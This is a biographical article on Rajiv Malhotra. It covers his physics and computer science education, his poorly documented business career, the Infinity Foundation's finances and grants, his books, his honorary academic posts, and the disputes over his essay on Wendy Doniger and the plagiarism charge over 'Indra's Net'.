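# Rajiv Malhotra's career: physics, the software industry, the Infinity Foundation and writing on artificial intelligence

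## Education and business career up to the mid-1990s

Rajiv Malhotra (born 15 September 1950 in New Delhi) is an Indian-American author and the founder of the Infinity Foundation, a non-profit organization in Princeton, New Jersey, that gives grants, publishes books and campaigns over the portrayal of India and Hinduism. He became known as a critic of Indology, the academic study of India's languages, texts, religions and history, which is based mainly in Western universities. Balakrishnan wrote in *The threats of 'Western Universalism'*, a newspaper review from March 2021, that Malhotra had spent some three decades attacking the use of Western history as the reference point for all humanity. The review covered his book on a different subject, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, a 520-page work published in India on 25 December 2020, according to the sales page *AI & The Future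 of Power* on Malhotra's website.

Malhotra says he earlier worked in the computer industry and owned companies in it. The accuracy of this account matters to readers of his AI book, because non-specialists have little else to help them decide how far to trust its technical parts. A reviewer who writes a column for Forbes thought the book worth reading but complained, in a review also titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, that its first chapter treats AI as if it were only deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data). The columnist attributed this to "a novice's confusion". The biographies issued by Malhotra, his foundation and his publishers, by contrast, describe him as a trained computer scientist. They are good evidence of what he claims, but there is hardly any other evidence about his business years.

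Writers also disagree about what to call him. When Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi made Malhotra an honorary lecturer in 2018, the news site The Quint introduced him as a "Hindutva ideologue". Hindutva, or Hindu nationalism, is the political ideology that defines Indian nationhood by Hindu identity, and is distinct from the Hindu religion. Some scholars also class Malhotra as a Hindu nationalist. The official biography *Rajiv Malhotra* (2024) calls him an "author and public intellectual". In *The interpretation of gods*, a 2004 feature for the University of Chicago's magazine, Braverman noted that Malhotra condemned violence and threats against scholars but had acknowledged that the Hindu right was using his arguments.

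### Physics in Delhi, computer science at Syracuse

Malhotra's first degree is the best-documented fact of his early years. The University of Delhi's *Rajiv Malhotra*, an alumni page from about 2005, lists a BSc with honours in physics from St. Stephen's College, one of the university's colleges. Most of the page reads like a biography that Malhotra or the Infinity Foundation supplied, but the university is in a position to know who holds its degrees.

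Braverman wrote that Malhotra studied computer science at Syracuse University, in New York State, and later accounts that name a university agree. None of them gives a year or the level of the degree, and web searches bring up no Syracuse record that does. In 2021 Malhotra told Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, an interview for an Indian journal of AI and law, that he "did artificial intelligence" as a computer science student in the United States nearly 50 years earlier. That suggests he was studying there in the early or middle 1970s, when he was in his early twenties, about the right age for someone coming from a three-year Delhi degree.

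Malhotra remembers the AI of his student days as "a very basic field", which is a fair description. It had little in common with AI today. Researchers mostly wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. These programs searched through possible moves in a game, proved theorems in logic, or followed typed instructions about a simulated table of toy blocks. By the middle of the decade, one could suggest treatments for blood infections using several hundred hand-written rules. Neural networks had fallen out of favour, and no computer of the time could have trained a modern one. Syracuse was a respectable place to learn about AI. The logician J. Alan Robinson, whose 1965 resolution method became a standard technique for mechanical theorem proving, taught there from the late 1960s, though no source connects Malhotra with him.

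This makes the Forbes columnist's complaint a little odd, because a student of the 1970s would have known AI almost entirely as something other than deep learning. The book's narrow definition probably came from Malhotra's later reading rather than from Syracuse. In *Inspiration behind Authoring the Book*, a reprint of the 2021 interview on his website, he dates his return to the subject to about five years earlier, when deep learning already dominated the field.

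### When the AI training entered the biographies

Malhotra's official biography now regularly includes the words "specializing in AI in the 1970s", but it did not always. Braverman (2004) mentioned only physics and computer science, and called Malhotra an "entrepreneur and activist". Nadumuri (2014), *Rajiv Malhotra*, a wiki entry that follows the official wording of the time, named the same two subjects and the same two institutions. An undated author page at HuffPost named the same subjects but not the institutions. Its list of books runs to 2016, and phrases such as "game-changing books" suggest that Malhotra's side wrote the text.

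The earliest version found with the phrase is *About the Author*, on the website of his earlier book *Being Different*, though an older one may exist. The page lists the AI book as "upcoming", which dates it to about 2020. The phrase later appeared in the biography that accompanies the AI book on NetGalley, a service that supplies advance copies to reviewers, and in the official biography of January 2024. The author page of the book's publisher, Rupa Publications' *Rajiv Malhotra*, gives his background as physics and computer science but mentions no specialization.

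The timing is only weak evidence of dishonesty. Malhotra had no particular reason to mention any AI coursework while writing about Sanskrit and comparative religion, but he had a clear reason to do so when promoting a book on AI. Computer science students did specialize in AI in the 1970s. However, none of the versions found from before the book supports the claim, so for now it rests on Malhotra's word.

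Malhotra told Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya that he had "done" artificial intelligence as a student, which could mean a thesis on the subject or a couple of courses. The word "specializing" suggests something closer to a thesis. A transcript or thesis title would settle the question. In the same answer, he said that he then set AI aside and went into the humanities, omitting about twenty years in business. No version of his biography mentions work on AI during those years.

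### Employers and companies

The HuffPost page has the fullest list of Malhotra's jobs, in this order: software development executive, senior executive at a Fortune 100 company (one of the hundred largest American companies by revenue), strategic consultant, and entrepreneur in information technology and media. The page has no dates, but the order is probably chronological, since the later official biographies also put a corporate career before the companies, and the two decades between Syracuse and the mid-1990s are long enough for all four. Nadumuri also mentions both information technology and media. Versions of the official biography from about 2020 onwards mention only "IT companies" and omit the media businesses.

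None of these accounts names an employer, a client, a product or any of the companies. Web searches turned up no names either, though they did not cover corporate filings, which should contain some trace of a man who owned 20 companies. Some of the omissions are understandable, since private firms of the 1980s often disappeared before the web existed, and a man who has changed careers may not want to publicise the old one. But people who held a senior post at one of America's hundred largest companies usually name the company, and without names nobody can judge how senior the post was, or how large or successful the businesses were.

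Press reports add little support for this account. The Quint gave the same sequence of executive, consultant and entrepreneur, but credited it to an online encyclopedia. Braverman, the only reporter cited here who corresponded with Malhotra, used the word "entrepreneur" without giving further detail.

Accounts of Malhotra's career differ on the number of companies. Besides those already introduced, they include India Speakers Bureau's *Rajiv Malhotra*, a booking agency's profile; Viswanathan's *Rajiv Malhotra* (2025), an admiring overview by one of his co-authors; *The Man Behind The Thought Revolution*, the introduction on Malhotra's website; and an interview with The Literature Today. The Infinity Foundation (2025) also printed a tribute by Swami Ramdev, the Indian yoga teacher and businessman, in a booklet for its 30th anniversary.

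| Account | Date | Companies | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost | about 2016 | 20 | several |
| *About the Author* | about 2020 | several | 20 |
| India Speakers Bureau | 2021 or later | 20 | several |
| *Rajiv Malhotra* | January 2024 | several | 20 |
| Viswanathan | January 2025 | several | over 20 |
| The Literature Today, introduction | about 2025 | several | over 20 |
| The Literature Today, Malhotra's own answer | about 2025 | several | 20 |
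| Ramdev, in Infinity Foundation | April 2025 | 20 | about 18 |
| *The Man Behind The Thought Revolution* | undated | several | over 20 |

The figure 20 appears in nearly every account, but not always for the same thing. HuffPost refers to 20 companies and "several" countries, while an account from about four years later refers to "several" companies and 20 countries. Someone may have swapped the two while shortening the text. In the Literature Today interview, the introduction differs from Malhotra's own answer on the same page.

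These versions are roughly compatible if Malhotra had one business that set up a local company in each country where it operated. A description of 20 companies in roughly 20 countries would then be accurate, and the other versions would be loosely accurate. But that would be a different achievement from founding 20 separate firms, and the wording doesn't establish which he did. The verb is "owned" at HuffPost, "founded" on his website, and "founded and ran" in the 2024 biography. A list of the companies would settle the question.

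Ramdev's tribute also describes how Malhotra's business career ended. In the foundation's translation from Hindi, Ramdev says that Malhotra took "just one symbolic dollar from each employee" and dedicated all the companies to his mission. The transaction is unclear. Malhotra may have handed the companies to the staff for a dollar each, or given them to the cause. Ramdev is also a poor witness, since he says he had been hearing Malhotra's name for nearly two decades, or since about 2005, ten years after the event. Another speaker in the same booklet, the entrepreneur Hari Kiran Vadlamani, says that he and Malhotra both had "successful exits" in their mid-40s, which in business ordinarily means profitable sales. Both men were praising a friend at an anniversary. Ramdev's account is best read as praise for renunciation, not as evidence that ownership of anything changed hands on those terms.

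### Leaving business

According to HuffPost, Malhotra retired at 44 and set up the foundation in 1994. He was 44 from 15 September 1994 to 14 September 1995, so if both the age and the year are right, he retired in the last three and a half months of 1994. Nadumuri also has him retiring in 1994 at 44. Later biographies give the "early 1990s", which fits less closely, as does Malhotra's statement to the interviewer Manish Pant, in about 2016, that he was in his early 40s when he began to think he should do something else. In a speech in Delhi in March 2025, which the Infinity Foundation printed in the same booklet, he spoke of a journey of 35 years, which would have started around 1990. He may have lost interest in business some years before he left it, which would fit all the dates, but he does not set out the sequence in any of these accounts.

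Explaining why he left business, Malhotra told Pant that he was making more money than he thought he deserved, that it felt like a windfall, and that accumulating more did not seem a good idea. He was also going through what he calls a spiritual transformation under a guru who has since died. In Hindu tradition, withdrawal from worldly affairs (*vanaprastha*) comes late in life, after work and family. But the guru advised doing such things early, while one still has the strength and clarity of mind for them, and Malhotra decided to give up business completely.

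Malhotra gave a less solemn account in his Delhi speech, describing his earlier self as "a tech guy, software guy" who was "chasing the money, chasing the technology" and then suddenly changed. He said his old friends were embarrassed and asked what had happened to him when he had been doing so well. One suggested a midlife crisis.

The two accounts broadly agree, but Malhotra gave both from memory more than twenty years later, to friendly audiences, and in neither does he mention a buyer, a price or the state of the businesses when he left them. He told the Delhi audience that he had never discussed his own life before and had started a memoir. It is to cover the last 35 years, so it will leave out most of his business career. A filmmaker in the room was planning a documentary and wanted other people's accounts, and Malhotra referred him to a friend from college for the years before the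 change.

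## The Infinity Foundation: from funding scholars to writing books

Malhotra founded the Infinity Foundation in late 1994 or early 1995 and has worked there full time since. At first it mostly gave money to universities, scholars and charities, but it now mostly produces books and videos, many of them his own. Private foundations in the United States must make their tax returns public, so this part of his career is much easier to check than his years in business. Malhotra signs the returns himself, but under penalty of perjury.

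### Founding date and aims

The Infinity Foundation's published history says it was created in 1994 "by private endowment", and Rajiv Malhotra's website gives the same year. The money was presumably Malhotra's, though the history doesn't name the donor. The sociologist Prema Kurien (2007) and the Sanskritist McComas Taylor (2011) give the year as 1995. In March 2025 Malhotra told supporters in Delhi that the foundation had "just turned 30", which fits either year.

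The most likely explanation is that he set it up around the turn of the year. Stensvold writes in *Blasphemies Compared* (2020) that he retired in 1994 at 44, which means he retired in the last months of that year. The foundation's financial year runs from July to June, so its first would have covered parts of both 1994 and 1995. The certificate of incorporation would give the exact day, but it doesn't appear in web searches.

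At first the foundation could give money only to other non-profit organizations, which did the work. In July 1997 it asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, to approve a wider purpose, which included "bridging Eastern philosophies with Western thought" and studying mystical disciplines. The IRS agreed that December. From then on the foundation could also pay individuals to travel, study or produce a particular piece of work.

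In an undated statement on its website, the Infinity Foundation divides its giving into "compassion" and "wisdom". Compassion covered food banks, the American Red Cross and groups helping people with AIDS. Wisdom meant promoting dialogue between East and West and a better understanding of Indian civilization. In the same statement, the foundation objects to fitting other cultures into a "Euro-Centric framework" and asks that those cultures help to shape the terms of discussion. It uses the term Indic studies in roughly this sense, for research on Indian civilization that starts from Indian categories.

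By 2025 the Infinity Foundation's tone had become more combative. In its anniversary booklet, the foundation put much more weight on fighting "Hinduphobia", its word for prejudice against Hindus, and on training "Intellectual Kshatriyas", named after the warrior class of classical Indian society.

### Where the money came from

*The Infinity Foundation Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of non-profit tax returns, has figures for most years since 2012. The table shows some of them, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

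| Year to June | Revenue | Donations received | Expenses | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 240,000 | 62,000 | 259,000 | 2,838,000 |
| 2015 | 365,000 | 99,000 | 315,000 | 3,207,000 |
| 2019 | 663,000 | 377,000 | 554,000 | 3,755,000 |
| 2021 | 1,261,000 | 830,000 | 595,000 | 4,379,000 |
| 2022 | 1,118,000 | 341,000 | 265,000 | 5,232,000 |
| 2023 | 690,000 | 570,000 | 568,000 | 5,351,000 |
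| 2024 | 746,000 | 541,000 | 358,000 | 5,739,000 |

In 2012 donations made up about a quarter of the foundation's revenue, and most of the rest came from investments. By 2024 donations made up nearly three quarters. The foundation had been a rich man's endowment, but by then it was also raising money from the public and saving much of what it raised.

The net assets in the table understate the foundation's wealth, because it records its shares at the price it paid for them. Siviq, another database of tax returns, lists the market value of all the foundation's assets as $8.8 million in June 2024. Some of the growth came from technology stocks. For example, Apple shares recorded at $4,599 were worth $549,297.

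Grantable's *Infinity Foundation*, a funding profile compiled from tax filings, lists $503,000 in donations from nine other foundations between 2020 and 2024, about a fifth of what the Infinity Foundation took in over roughly the same period. The Vashisht Foundation gave $250,000 of this in a single gift. The anniversary booklet describes Nagesh Bhandari, a surgeon who founded Indus University in India, as one of the largest and steadiest donors but gives no amount.

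### Who ran it

Until November 2021, the only trustees besides Malhotra were two people who shared his surname. Three outsiders then replaced them, including Vijaya Viswanathan, his co-author. Malhotra has remained president. The foundation paid him about $8,000 a year in 2019 and 2020 and has paid him nothing since, although its tax return for the year to June 2024 lists him as working 40 hours a week.

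On the same return, the foundation ticked a box for private foundations that are converting to public charities over 60 months. Public charities usually have to get a substantial share of their support from the public, so the new trustees and the growth in donations may both be part of that change.

Malhotra is often described as the foundation's only full-time worker, with an advisory board made up mostly of people from the software industry and no academics. The description comes from *Race, Nation, and Empire in American History*, a 2007 collection edited by Campbell, Guterl and Lee, so it applies to the early or mid-2000s at the latest. It was out of date by the end of the 2010s. Officers' pay rose from $13,000 in the year to June 2013 to $58,000 the following year, which looks like the start of a proper salary. The return for the year to June 2021, as reproduced by Siviq, lists two successive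 secretaries as full-time, one of them paid $71,348.

The American office has since shrunk. In the year to June 2024, its only paid officer was a part-time secretary who earned $12,519, and all other wages came to $54,000. The research team works mainly through a sister organization in India. The Infinity Foundation's *IF newsletter March 2024 quarter* (2024) names Shalini P.V. as the Indian organization's managing trustee and deputy chief executive, and calls Malhotra "our founder, mentor and guide". Infinity Foundation India's staff page lists a statistician who handles Hindi translation, a dancer who works part time, and an intern.

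In Delhi in March 2025, Malhotra introduced seven or eight of these younger colleagues as his "secret weapon" and said he had deliberately kept them out of sight. One of them, Anurag Sharma, left a job at British Petroleum to join and now oversees translations into Hindi and Sanskrit. The American returns don't cover the Indian organization's accounts, so they understate the size of the whole operation.

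### The grants

Some of the best-known grants went to universities that Malhotra later attacked. The foundation paid for a visiting professorship in Indic studies at Harvard and for classes in yoga and Hindi at Rutgers. At Columbia it supported the translation of the Tengyur, the treatises and commentaries of the Tibetan Buddhist canon. The Tengyur is relevant to a foundation devoted to India because much of it was translated from Sanskrit, and many of the originals are lost. The accounts consulted here do not include the amounts of these three grants.

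According to the anniversary booklet, the foundation also gave financial and intellectual help to CAPEEM, a group that fought over how California's school textbooks portray Hinduism. Kurien writes that the foundation started a short-lived offshoot, the Educational Council of Indic Traditions, in 2000 and disbanded it as Indic studies became the foundation's main focus.

The foundation's website reports "over 400 grants", as does its 2022 tax filing, which Intellispect's *The Infinity Foundation Inc* reproduces. In March 2025, Malhotra spoke of 400 "projects" over 35 years, five years longer than the foundation had existed. The booklet's summary of his speech that April gives about 400 "activities" concerning schools, universities and government policy. These totals may count different things, since a grant to a food bank would hardly be an activity of that kind, and a campaign against a textbook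 could be an activity without any grant.

So 400 is best treated as a rough total of everything the foundation has done. Its tax returns could give a better count, because a private foundation has to list its grants on them. ProPublica links to the returns going back to the year ending June 2001.

The foundation's recent grants are small. Impala, a database for fundraisers, lists grants of $20,000 to the Guruji Sangat Foundation in New Jersey and $4,000 to Tibet House US, co-founded by Robert Thurman, the Columbia professor behind the Tengyur project. Impala puts the median first grant to a recipient at $2,300.

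The foundation also uses the word "grant" differently now. According to Cause IQ's *Infinity Foundation*, a profile based mainly on the return for the year to June 2023, the grant money goes mostly to research scholars, editors, translators, and assistants who prepare subtitles and transcripts. These people seem to work on the foundation's own books and videos. In the following year, grants of all kinds came to $72,146, a fifth of total expenses.

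### Why Malhotra began writing

Malhotra told Pant that he first paid "official scholars with fancy degrees" but found them mediocre and stuck in old ways of thinking, so he gradually took up the work himself. He gives a somewhat different reason in a report by WAVES, an association for Vedic studies that he has supported. He says he funded research at Harvard and at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi and found a deep bias that got in the way of the results.

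A patron can fix mediocrity by choosing better scholars, but if the whole field is biased, more money makes things worse. Malhotra's later arguments rest on the charge of bias. In his anniversary speech he said that philanthropists who fund existing academic institutions merely prop up the status quo. He names none of the disappointing scholars in either account, so their side is missing.

Malhotra's move from funding scholars to writing books was fairly gradual. The foundation dates his own studies of Western thought to 1994–2001, when he was supposedly leaving the research to others. It continued to fund and publish other writers after he became an author, but its money came to serve his ideas rather than theirs.

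Krishnan Ramaswamy, a scientist who worked with him, recalls in the booklet that Malhotra used a business analogy to explain his choice of target. He compared newspapers to retailers of ideas about India, the schools and colleges that train journalists to wholesalers, and universities to manufacturers that also do the research, since their fieldworkers gather the material that ends up in textbooks. On this view, complaining to a newspaper about an article achieves little, and a critic should challenge the professors instead. The analysis is reasonable, though it leaves out how often journalists ignore professors.

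### Purva paksha and Western universalism

Malhotra took his method from classical Indian debate, in which a philosopher first sets out the opponent's position (*purva paksha*) and then replies (*uttara paksha*). The first step is demanding because the opponent should be able to recognise the position as stated. Malhotra told Pant that Indian thinkers had practised this with one another for centuries but neglected to do so with Muslims and Christians, even after both had settled in India. He counts that neglect among the causes of India's decline. In 2025 he explained the method in terms of his first profession, as working out the opponent's algorithm to write a better one.

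Malhotra usually criticizes what he calls Western universalism, the habit of treating Western history and concepts as the standard for all humanity. He looks for a Western category that is treated as neutral, such as "religion", and asks what it leaves out. He argues that dharma is not the same as religion, nor *Ishvara* the same as God, and that scholars who translate the words that way bring in Christian assumptions. He therefore wants writers in English to keep such Sanskrit terms.

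*The Battle for Sanskrit* (2016) uses both tools against the work of Sheldon Pollock, a Sanskrit scholar at Columbia who examined how the language had served kings and social hierarchy and argued that it had died as a literary language centuries ago. Malhotra first describes Pollock's approach, then replies that Western social theory has displaced the tradition's own rules for interpreting texts.

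He also complained to Pant of a double standard, saying that Greek and Latin had their own ties to slavery and conquest but nobody holds this against the classics. The complaint is weaker than it looks, because classicists have written a great deal about ancient slavery and empire, and some are as hard on their own field as Pollock is on Sanskrit.

Jonathan Edelmann, a scholar of Hinduism, raised a more basic objection in 2013. He argued that purva paksha requires the debater to speak from within a particular school of thought, and that Malhotra had none. Malhotra may have come to see this as a gap himself. In his April 2025 speech, he said he was developing a school of thought and that Rishihood University in India was discussing a centre to teach it.

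### The books

The foundation's early publishing relied on other people's expertise. It sponsored a 14-volume series on the history of Indian science and technology, a subject on which Indus University was a partner, and a three-volume textbook of Indian psychology. The books that made Malhotra's name as an author came later:

- *Breaking India* (2011), written with Aravindan Neelakandan, argues that Western churches, academics and human rights groups encourage separatism among South Indians and Dalits, the castes once called untouchable.
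- *Being Different* (2011) turns the usual arrangement round and examines the West from the standpoint of the Indian traditions, which Malhotra considers irreconcilable with Judaism and Christianity on basic points.
- *Indra's Net* (2014), over which two scholars later accused him of plagiarism, rejects the theory that modern thinkers invented the unity of Hinduism.
- *The Battle for Sanskrit* (2016) is the reply to Pollock, and about ten translators have since put it into Sanskrit so that traditional scholars can read it.
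- *Snakes in the Ganga* (2022), written with Viswanathan, accuses Harvard and its Indian donors of importing American theories of race into arguments about caste.

These books had influential readers. G. D. Bakshi, a retired major general, says in the booklet that the Vivekananda International Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, was eager to launch *Breaking India*. Its director at the time, Ajit Doval, later became India's national security adviser. The Infinity Foundation earned only $22,591 from book royalties in the year to June 2024, about 3 per cent of its revenue.

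### The anniversary and after

The foundation celebrated its 30th anniversary in New Jersey on 19 and 20 April 2025. It says more than 1,000 people attended. For the occasion, its staff compiled five volumes on its history, covering 100 of its 400 projects. According to the foundation's anniversary page, the volumes deal with the mind sciences, American schools, the portrayal of the god Rama in the United States, Sanskrit, and a 2002 conference. The conference volume prints 36 papers together for the first time. It may be the most useful of the five to outsiders, since the others are largely the foundation's account of its own campaigns.

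A trustee read out a message from Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, dated 16 April 2025, which called the foundation "one of the pioneers in this space". Earlier that month, Thanedar, a member of the US House of Representatives from Michigan, had praised the foundation in the Congressional Record. *Recognizing the Contributions of Rajiv Malhotra and the Infinity Foundation* (Thanedar, 2025) appeared under "Extensions of Remarks", where members can place tributes without a House vote. It compares the foundation to a banyan tree that shelters other Hindu organizations, an image the foundation also used for the event. Malhotra's friend, the entrepreneur Hari Kiran Vadlamani, used his speech to regret that India's government had not recognised Malhotra's work and to ask that he receive a Padma Bhushan, one of the country's highest civilian awards.

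At the gala, Malhotra launched the Banyan Tree Initiative, which is meant to help Hindu and allied organizations cooperate more closely. He named some 45 groups as partners or friends. He also presented plans for a certificate for *satvik* food, prepared according to Hindu ideas of purity, to compete with halal labels, and for a "Dharma Index" that would rate companies and institutions by Indian criteria.

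The Infinity Foundation's *IF newsletter September 2024 quarter* (2025) reports the launch of *The Battle for Consciousness Theory* at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. The book accuses the American writer Ken Wilber of appropriating and distorting the ideas of the Indian philosopher Sri Aurobindo. By 2026 Malhotra's website also listed *Who Is Raising Your Children?*, *Ten Heads of Ravana* and *Varna Jati Caste*, and the foundation's YouTube channel had 584,000 subscribers.

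At the Delhi gathering in March 2025, Malhotra said he had published 16 books and had another 20 to finish. He was 74 and had told Vadlamani that he intended to work until he was 90.

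## University posts and standing among scholars

Malhotra has never had an academic career, but universities and research institutes have appointed him to boards and made him an honorary professor. Scholars of Hinduism know him mainly as a critic of their field. In 2002 he published a long attack on one of its leading figures, and in 2015 two scholars accused him of plagiarism.

### Boards and honorary posts

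Malhotra's best-documented university post is at the Center for Indic Studies of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth. The first issue of the centre's newsletter, *Bhagirathi* (2001), announced the centre's founding. By August 2008 Malhotra was chairman of its board of governors. That month, according to *Bhagirathi* (2008), the board approved an agreement with a foundation that had pledged $1 million for teaching based on Vedic traditions, so the chairman had some influence. Malhotra also suggested separating Indic studies from South Asian studies, and the dean of arts and sciences agreed. According to Kurien's *A Place at the Multicultural Table* (2007), the label mattered to Malhotra because he thinks South Asian studies gives India a false unity with its Muslim neighbours and dwells on its internal divisions.

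It is unclear whether he still holds the post. *The Man Behind The Thought Revolution*, the biography on his website, calls him the chairman, and so does UMass Dartmouth's undated *Board Members* page. But that page also lists Dnyaneshwar Mulay as India's consul general in New York, a job Mulay left in 2016, so it is about ten years out of date. The centre has remained active. UMass Dartmouth's *Current Events* has a call for papers for an online congress in October 2021 on Vedanta, a group of Hindu philosophical schools. Malhotra spoke at the July 2009 congress.

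There is less evidence for two other posts. According to the 2007 collection edited by Campbell, Guterl and Lee, Malhotra sat on the board of a foundation for Indic philosophy and culture based at the Claremont Colleges in California. His website doesn't mention this post, so he has probably left it. The website does list him on the advisory board of the Indian Institute of Advanced Study in Shimla, a research institute funded by the Indian government, but it gives no dates and is the only evidence found for that post.

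Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in Delhi made him an honorary professor at its Centre for Media Studies in October 2018. Business Standard's *Rajiv Malhotra, Swapan Dasgupta appointed as JNU honorary professors*, a news agency report, quotes a tweet in which Malhotra linked to the centre's faculty page and called himself a "visiting prof". He gave his first lecture on 6 November, on Sanskrit words that he considers untranslatable. The School of Sanskrit and Indic Studies organized the lecture, which suggests that his ties to the media centre were loose. His website biography, written after the AI book, does not mention JNU, so this appointment has probably ended too.

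The appointment made some academics uneasy. The Week (2018) reported that critics cited the plagiarism accusation and his alleged remarks about minorities. The Quint reported that during floods in Kerala that August, he had asked people to donate to help the state's Hindus, saying that Christians and Muslims were raising money mainly for their own. He had made the appeal in a tweet, which he later deleted.

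Malhotra told an audience in Delhi in March 2025 that the Infinity Foundation and Indus University had "now set up a center for Indic studies", but he gave no details of its staff or courses. Another centre, at Rishihood University, was still under discussion in April 2025, and it is not clear whether it ever opened.

### How he came to hold them

None of these posts requires a research record. Governing and advisory boards often include donors, business people and community leaders, and Malhotra was all three. The board in Massachusetts also included his friend Vadlamani and the director of the foundation that had pledged the $1 million. Scientists and engineers ran the centre, so Malhotra's lack of a humanities degree would hardly have stood out there. The centre's director in 2008, Bal Ram Singh, was a biochemist who once presented, with two co-authors, a model of consciousness based on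 the kinetic theory of gases.

Politics probably mattered more at JNU. The university appointed Malhotra alongside Swapan Dasgupta, a journalist and member of parliament aligned with the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party. It also appointed Subhash Kak, a computer scientist who writes on Vedic thought. The Wire counted these appointments among the controversies under the vice-chancellor, M. Jagadesh Kumar. Personal connections may also have helped, since JNU had signed an exchange agreement with UMass Dartmouth in 2008 and Kak had spoken at the centre there.

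Malhotra considers his lack of formal training an advantage. In a 2005 letter to the *University of Chicago Magazine*, he argued that a balanced picture of India needs "noncareer intellectuals" who are free of academic cronyism. In his view, doctoral programmes teach students ready-made theories, and academics' careers then depend on the approval of others who learned the same theories. He believes that someone with their own money and no career to protect can question those theories.

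The reception of *Kali's Child* (1995), a study of the Bengali saint Ramakrishna by Jeffrey Kripal, a former student at Chicago, gives this view some support. Braverman reported that the American Academy of Religion gave it a prize for the best first book in its field. Two swamis of the Ramakrishna Order then found errors in its translations, and Kripal apologized and corrected them. Outsiders had caught mistakes that the prize committee missed or forgave, but they needed to know Bengali to do it. One of them also published his criticism in an academic journal, which would presumably have refused it if the field were a closed circle of cronies. The episode is a reason to listen to critics outside the universities, but it doesn't show that they are better off without training.

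### "Wendy's Child Syndrome"

Malhotra's best-known essay grew out of a confrontation with Wendy Doniger, a historian of religions at the University of Chicago who had written, edited or translated more than 20 books. At a conference in Nashville in November 2000, he asked her about psychoanalysis. Doniger remembers him asking whether she had ever been analysed and what right she had to psychoanalyse Hindu texts. Malhotra remembers suggesting that someone psychoanalyse her, and says she took it well.

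He published "Wendy's Child Syndrome" in 2002 on Sulekha, a website for the Indian community. The essay has more than 23,000 words and 91 footnotes, and it drew over 22,000 hits in two years. He argues that Doniger is the most powerful person in the academic study of Hinduism, that she and her students eroticize the religion by reading Freudian themes into it, and that they advance one another's careers. He adds that few scholars working from an Indian perspective can answer them because India hardly teaches religious studies. He concludes that scholars "should criticize but not define another's religion".

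One of his main examples is Kripal, who argued that unconscious homoerotic desires drove the mystical experiences of the saint Ramakrishna. Another is Paul Courtright of Emory University, whose 1985 book on the elephant-headed god Ganesha includes an Oedipal reading of the story in which Shiva beheads the boy guarding his mother's door.

The "syndrome" is Malhotra's diagnosis of the scholars themselves. He told Braverman that many white scholars take up Hinduism out of voyeurism, or to escape the sexual restrictions of their own culture. He presented this as a serious hypothesis and said that his sample had grown, but he was relying on the kind of speculation he objected to, with no more evidence. The diagnosis would work better as a parody, showing that perhaps one can't diagnose a dead saint from his biography any more than one can diagnose Doniger's students from their books.

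The scholars he attacked conceded some points. John Stratton Hawley of Barnard College agreed that the field needed more Hindus, though he blamed the shortage on the field's history and immigrant families' career choices. Vijay Prashad, a Marxist historian who had debated Malhotra online, agreed that American academics rarely talk to the public and said that Malhotra exploited their silence. Prashad also accused him of trying to "rebrand India" and of inventing a single Indic thought where there were many schools.

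Doniger, Courtright and Kripal conceded little on the central charge. Doniger said that a Sanskrit word may have ten meanings, and that a translator who picks an attested sexual meaning may be wrong about what the author meant but hasn't invented the meaning. She and Courtright described the Freudian reading as one interpretation among several. Kripal pointed out that he had applied the same methods to Christian, Jewish and Islamic mysticism, and to himself. That is a good answer to the charge of singling out Hinduism, but not to the objection that the method itself is unreliable.

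Students in Louisiana collected 7,000 signatures demanding an apology from Courtright and the recall of his book. The book disappeared from Indian bookshops, and Courtright received death threats. In November 2003 someone threw an egg at Doniger during a lecture in London. Malhotra's essay helped spread the anger but didn't start all of it. A Calcutta newspaper had set off a campaign against Kripal's book in 1997, and an attempt to ban it reached India's parliament in 2001.

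Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher at Chicago, discussed the affair in *The Clash Within* (2007). She considered Malhotra the chief antagonist in a "war" by the Hindu right on American scholars. She accused him of ignoring the normal standards of argument and called his approach "a postmodern power play in the guise of defense of tradition", meaning that he claims to defend an old body of truth but treats scholarship as a contest over who gets to speak. Nussbaum is a colleague of Doniger's and later edited a book with her, so she is hardly neutral, but her criticism fits the passages in which Malhotra explains a scholar's conclusions by race or private desires instead of showing that they are false. It is less fair to his complaints about translation, which anyone who knows the languages can check.

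Malhotra replied to Braverman's article in a letter to University of Chicago Magazine. He said that she had ignored almost all of the 30 scholars he had introduced her to and had used Prashad as a stand-in for the establishment. He also objected that she had confused Indian politics with the concerns of a Hindu minority in America. Braverman did quote Malhotra at length, along with Arvind Sharma, a Hindu professor at McGill University who thought that insiders and outsiders each saw part of the truth. Malhotra weakened his case by asking at the end whether Chicago's teaching would "produce more Abu Ghraibs", referring to the prison in Iraq where American soldiers had tortured detainees.

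### The plagiarism charge

In July 2015 Richard Fox Young, a historian of religions at Princeton Theological Seminary, accused Malhotra of copying from other writers. Young had studied Malhotra's work for an essay published the year before. According to The Quint, he alleged that Malhotra had copied text verbatim and used ideas without acknowledgement. The dispute was mainly over how *Indra's Net* (2014) used *Unifying Hinduism* (2010) by Andrew Nicholson, a scholar of Indian philosophy. Nicholson agreed that Malhotra had plagiarized his book, and added that Malhotra "twists the words and arguments of respectable scholars to suit his own ends".

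One passage illustrates both complaints. Nicholson had written that the challenge for the 16th-century philosopher Vijnanabhikshu was to show that his "complementary model" was superior to models emphasizing "conflict and contradiction". He also credited Vijnanabhikshu with "philosophical and interpretive ingenuity". Malhotra used nearly the same two sentences, including all three phrases with small changes, about Swami Vivekananda, who lived some three centuries later. An endnote follows, but the pages of Nicholson's book at issue do not mention Vivekananda.

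According to The Wire, Malhotra didn't deny the charges at first, but wrote on Twitter that Young's academic standards were "too high". He later told Nicholson that he had cited him 30 times and so could have had no bad intent. The citations are a reasonable defence against the charge of hiding his source, but they don't explain the copied wording. Under ordinary academic rules, sentences this close to the original need quotation marks even when a note cites the source.

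Malhotra also accused Nicholson of taking ideas from Indian sources and presenting them as original. He said Western scholars should have to credit their Indian sources, written and oral, as carefully as they expected him to credit their own work. The point about oral sources deserves attention, because many Western Sanskritists have learned from traditional scholars whom they mention only in their acknowledgements. But even if Nicholson had failed to credit someone, that wouldn't have entitled Malhotra to use Nicholson's sentences.

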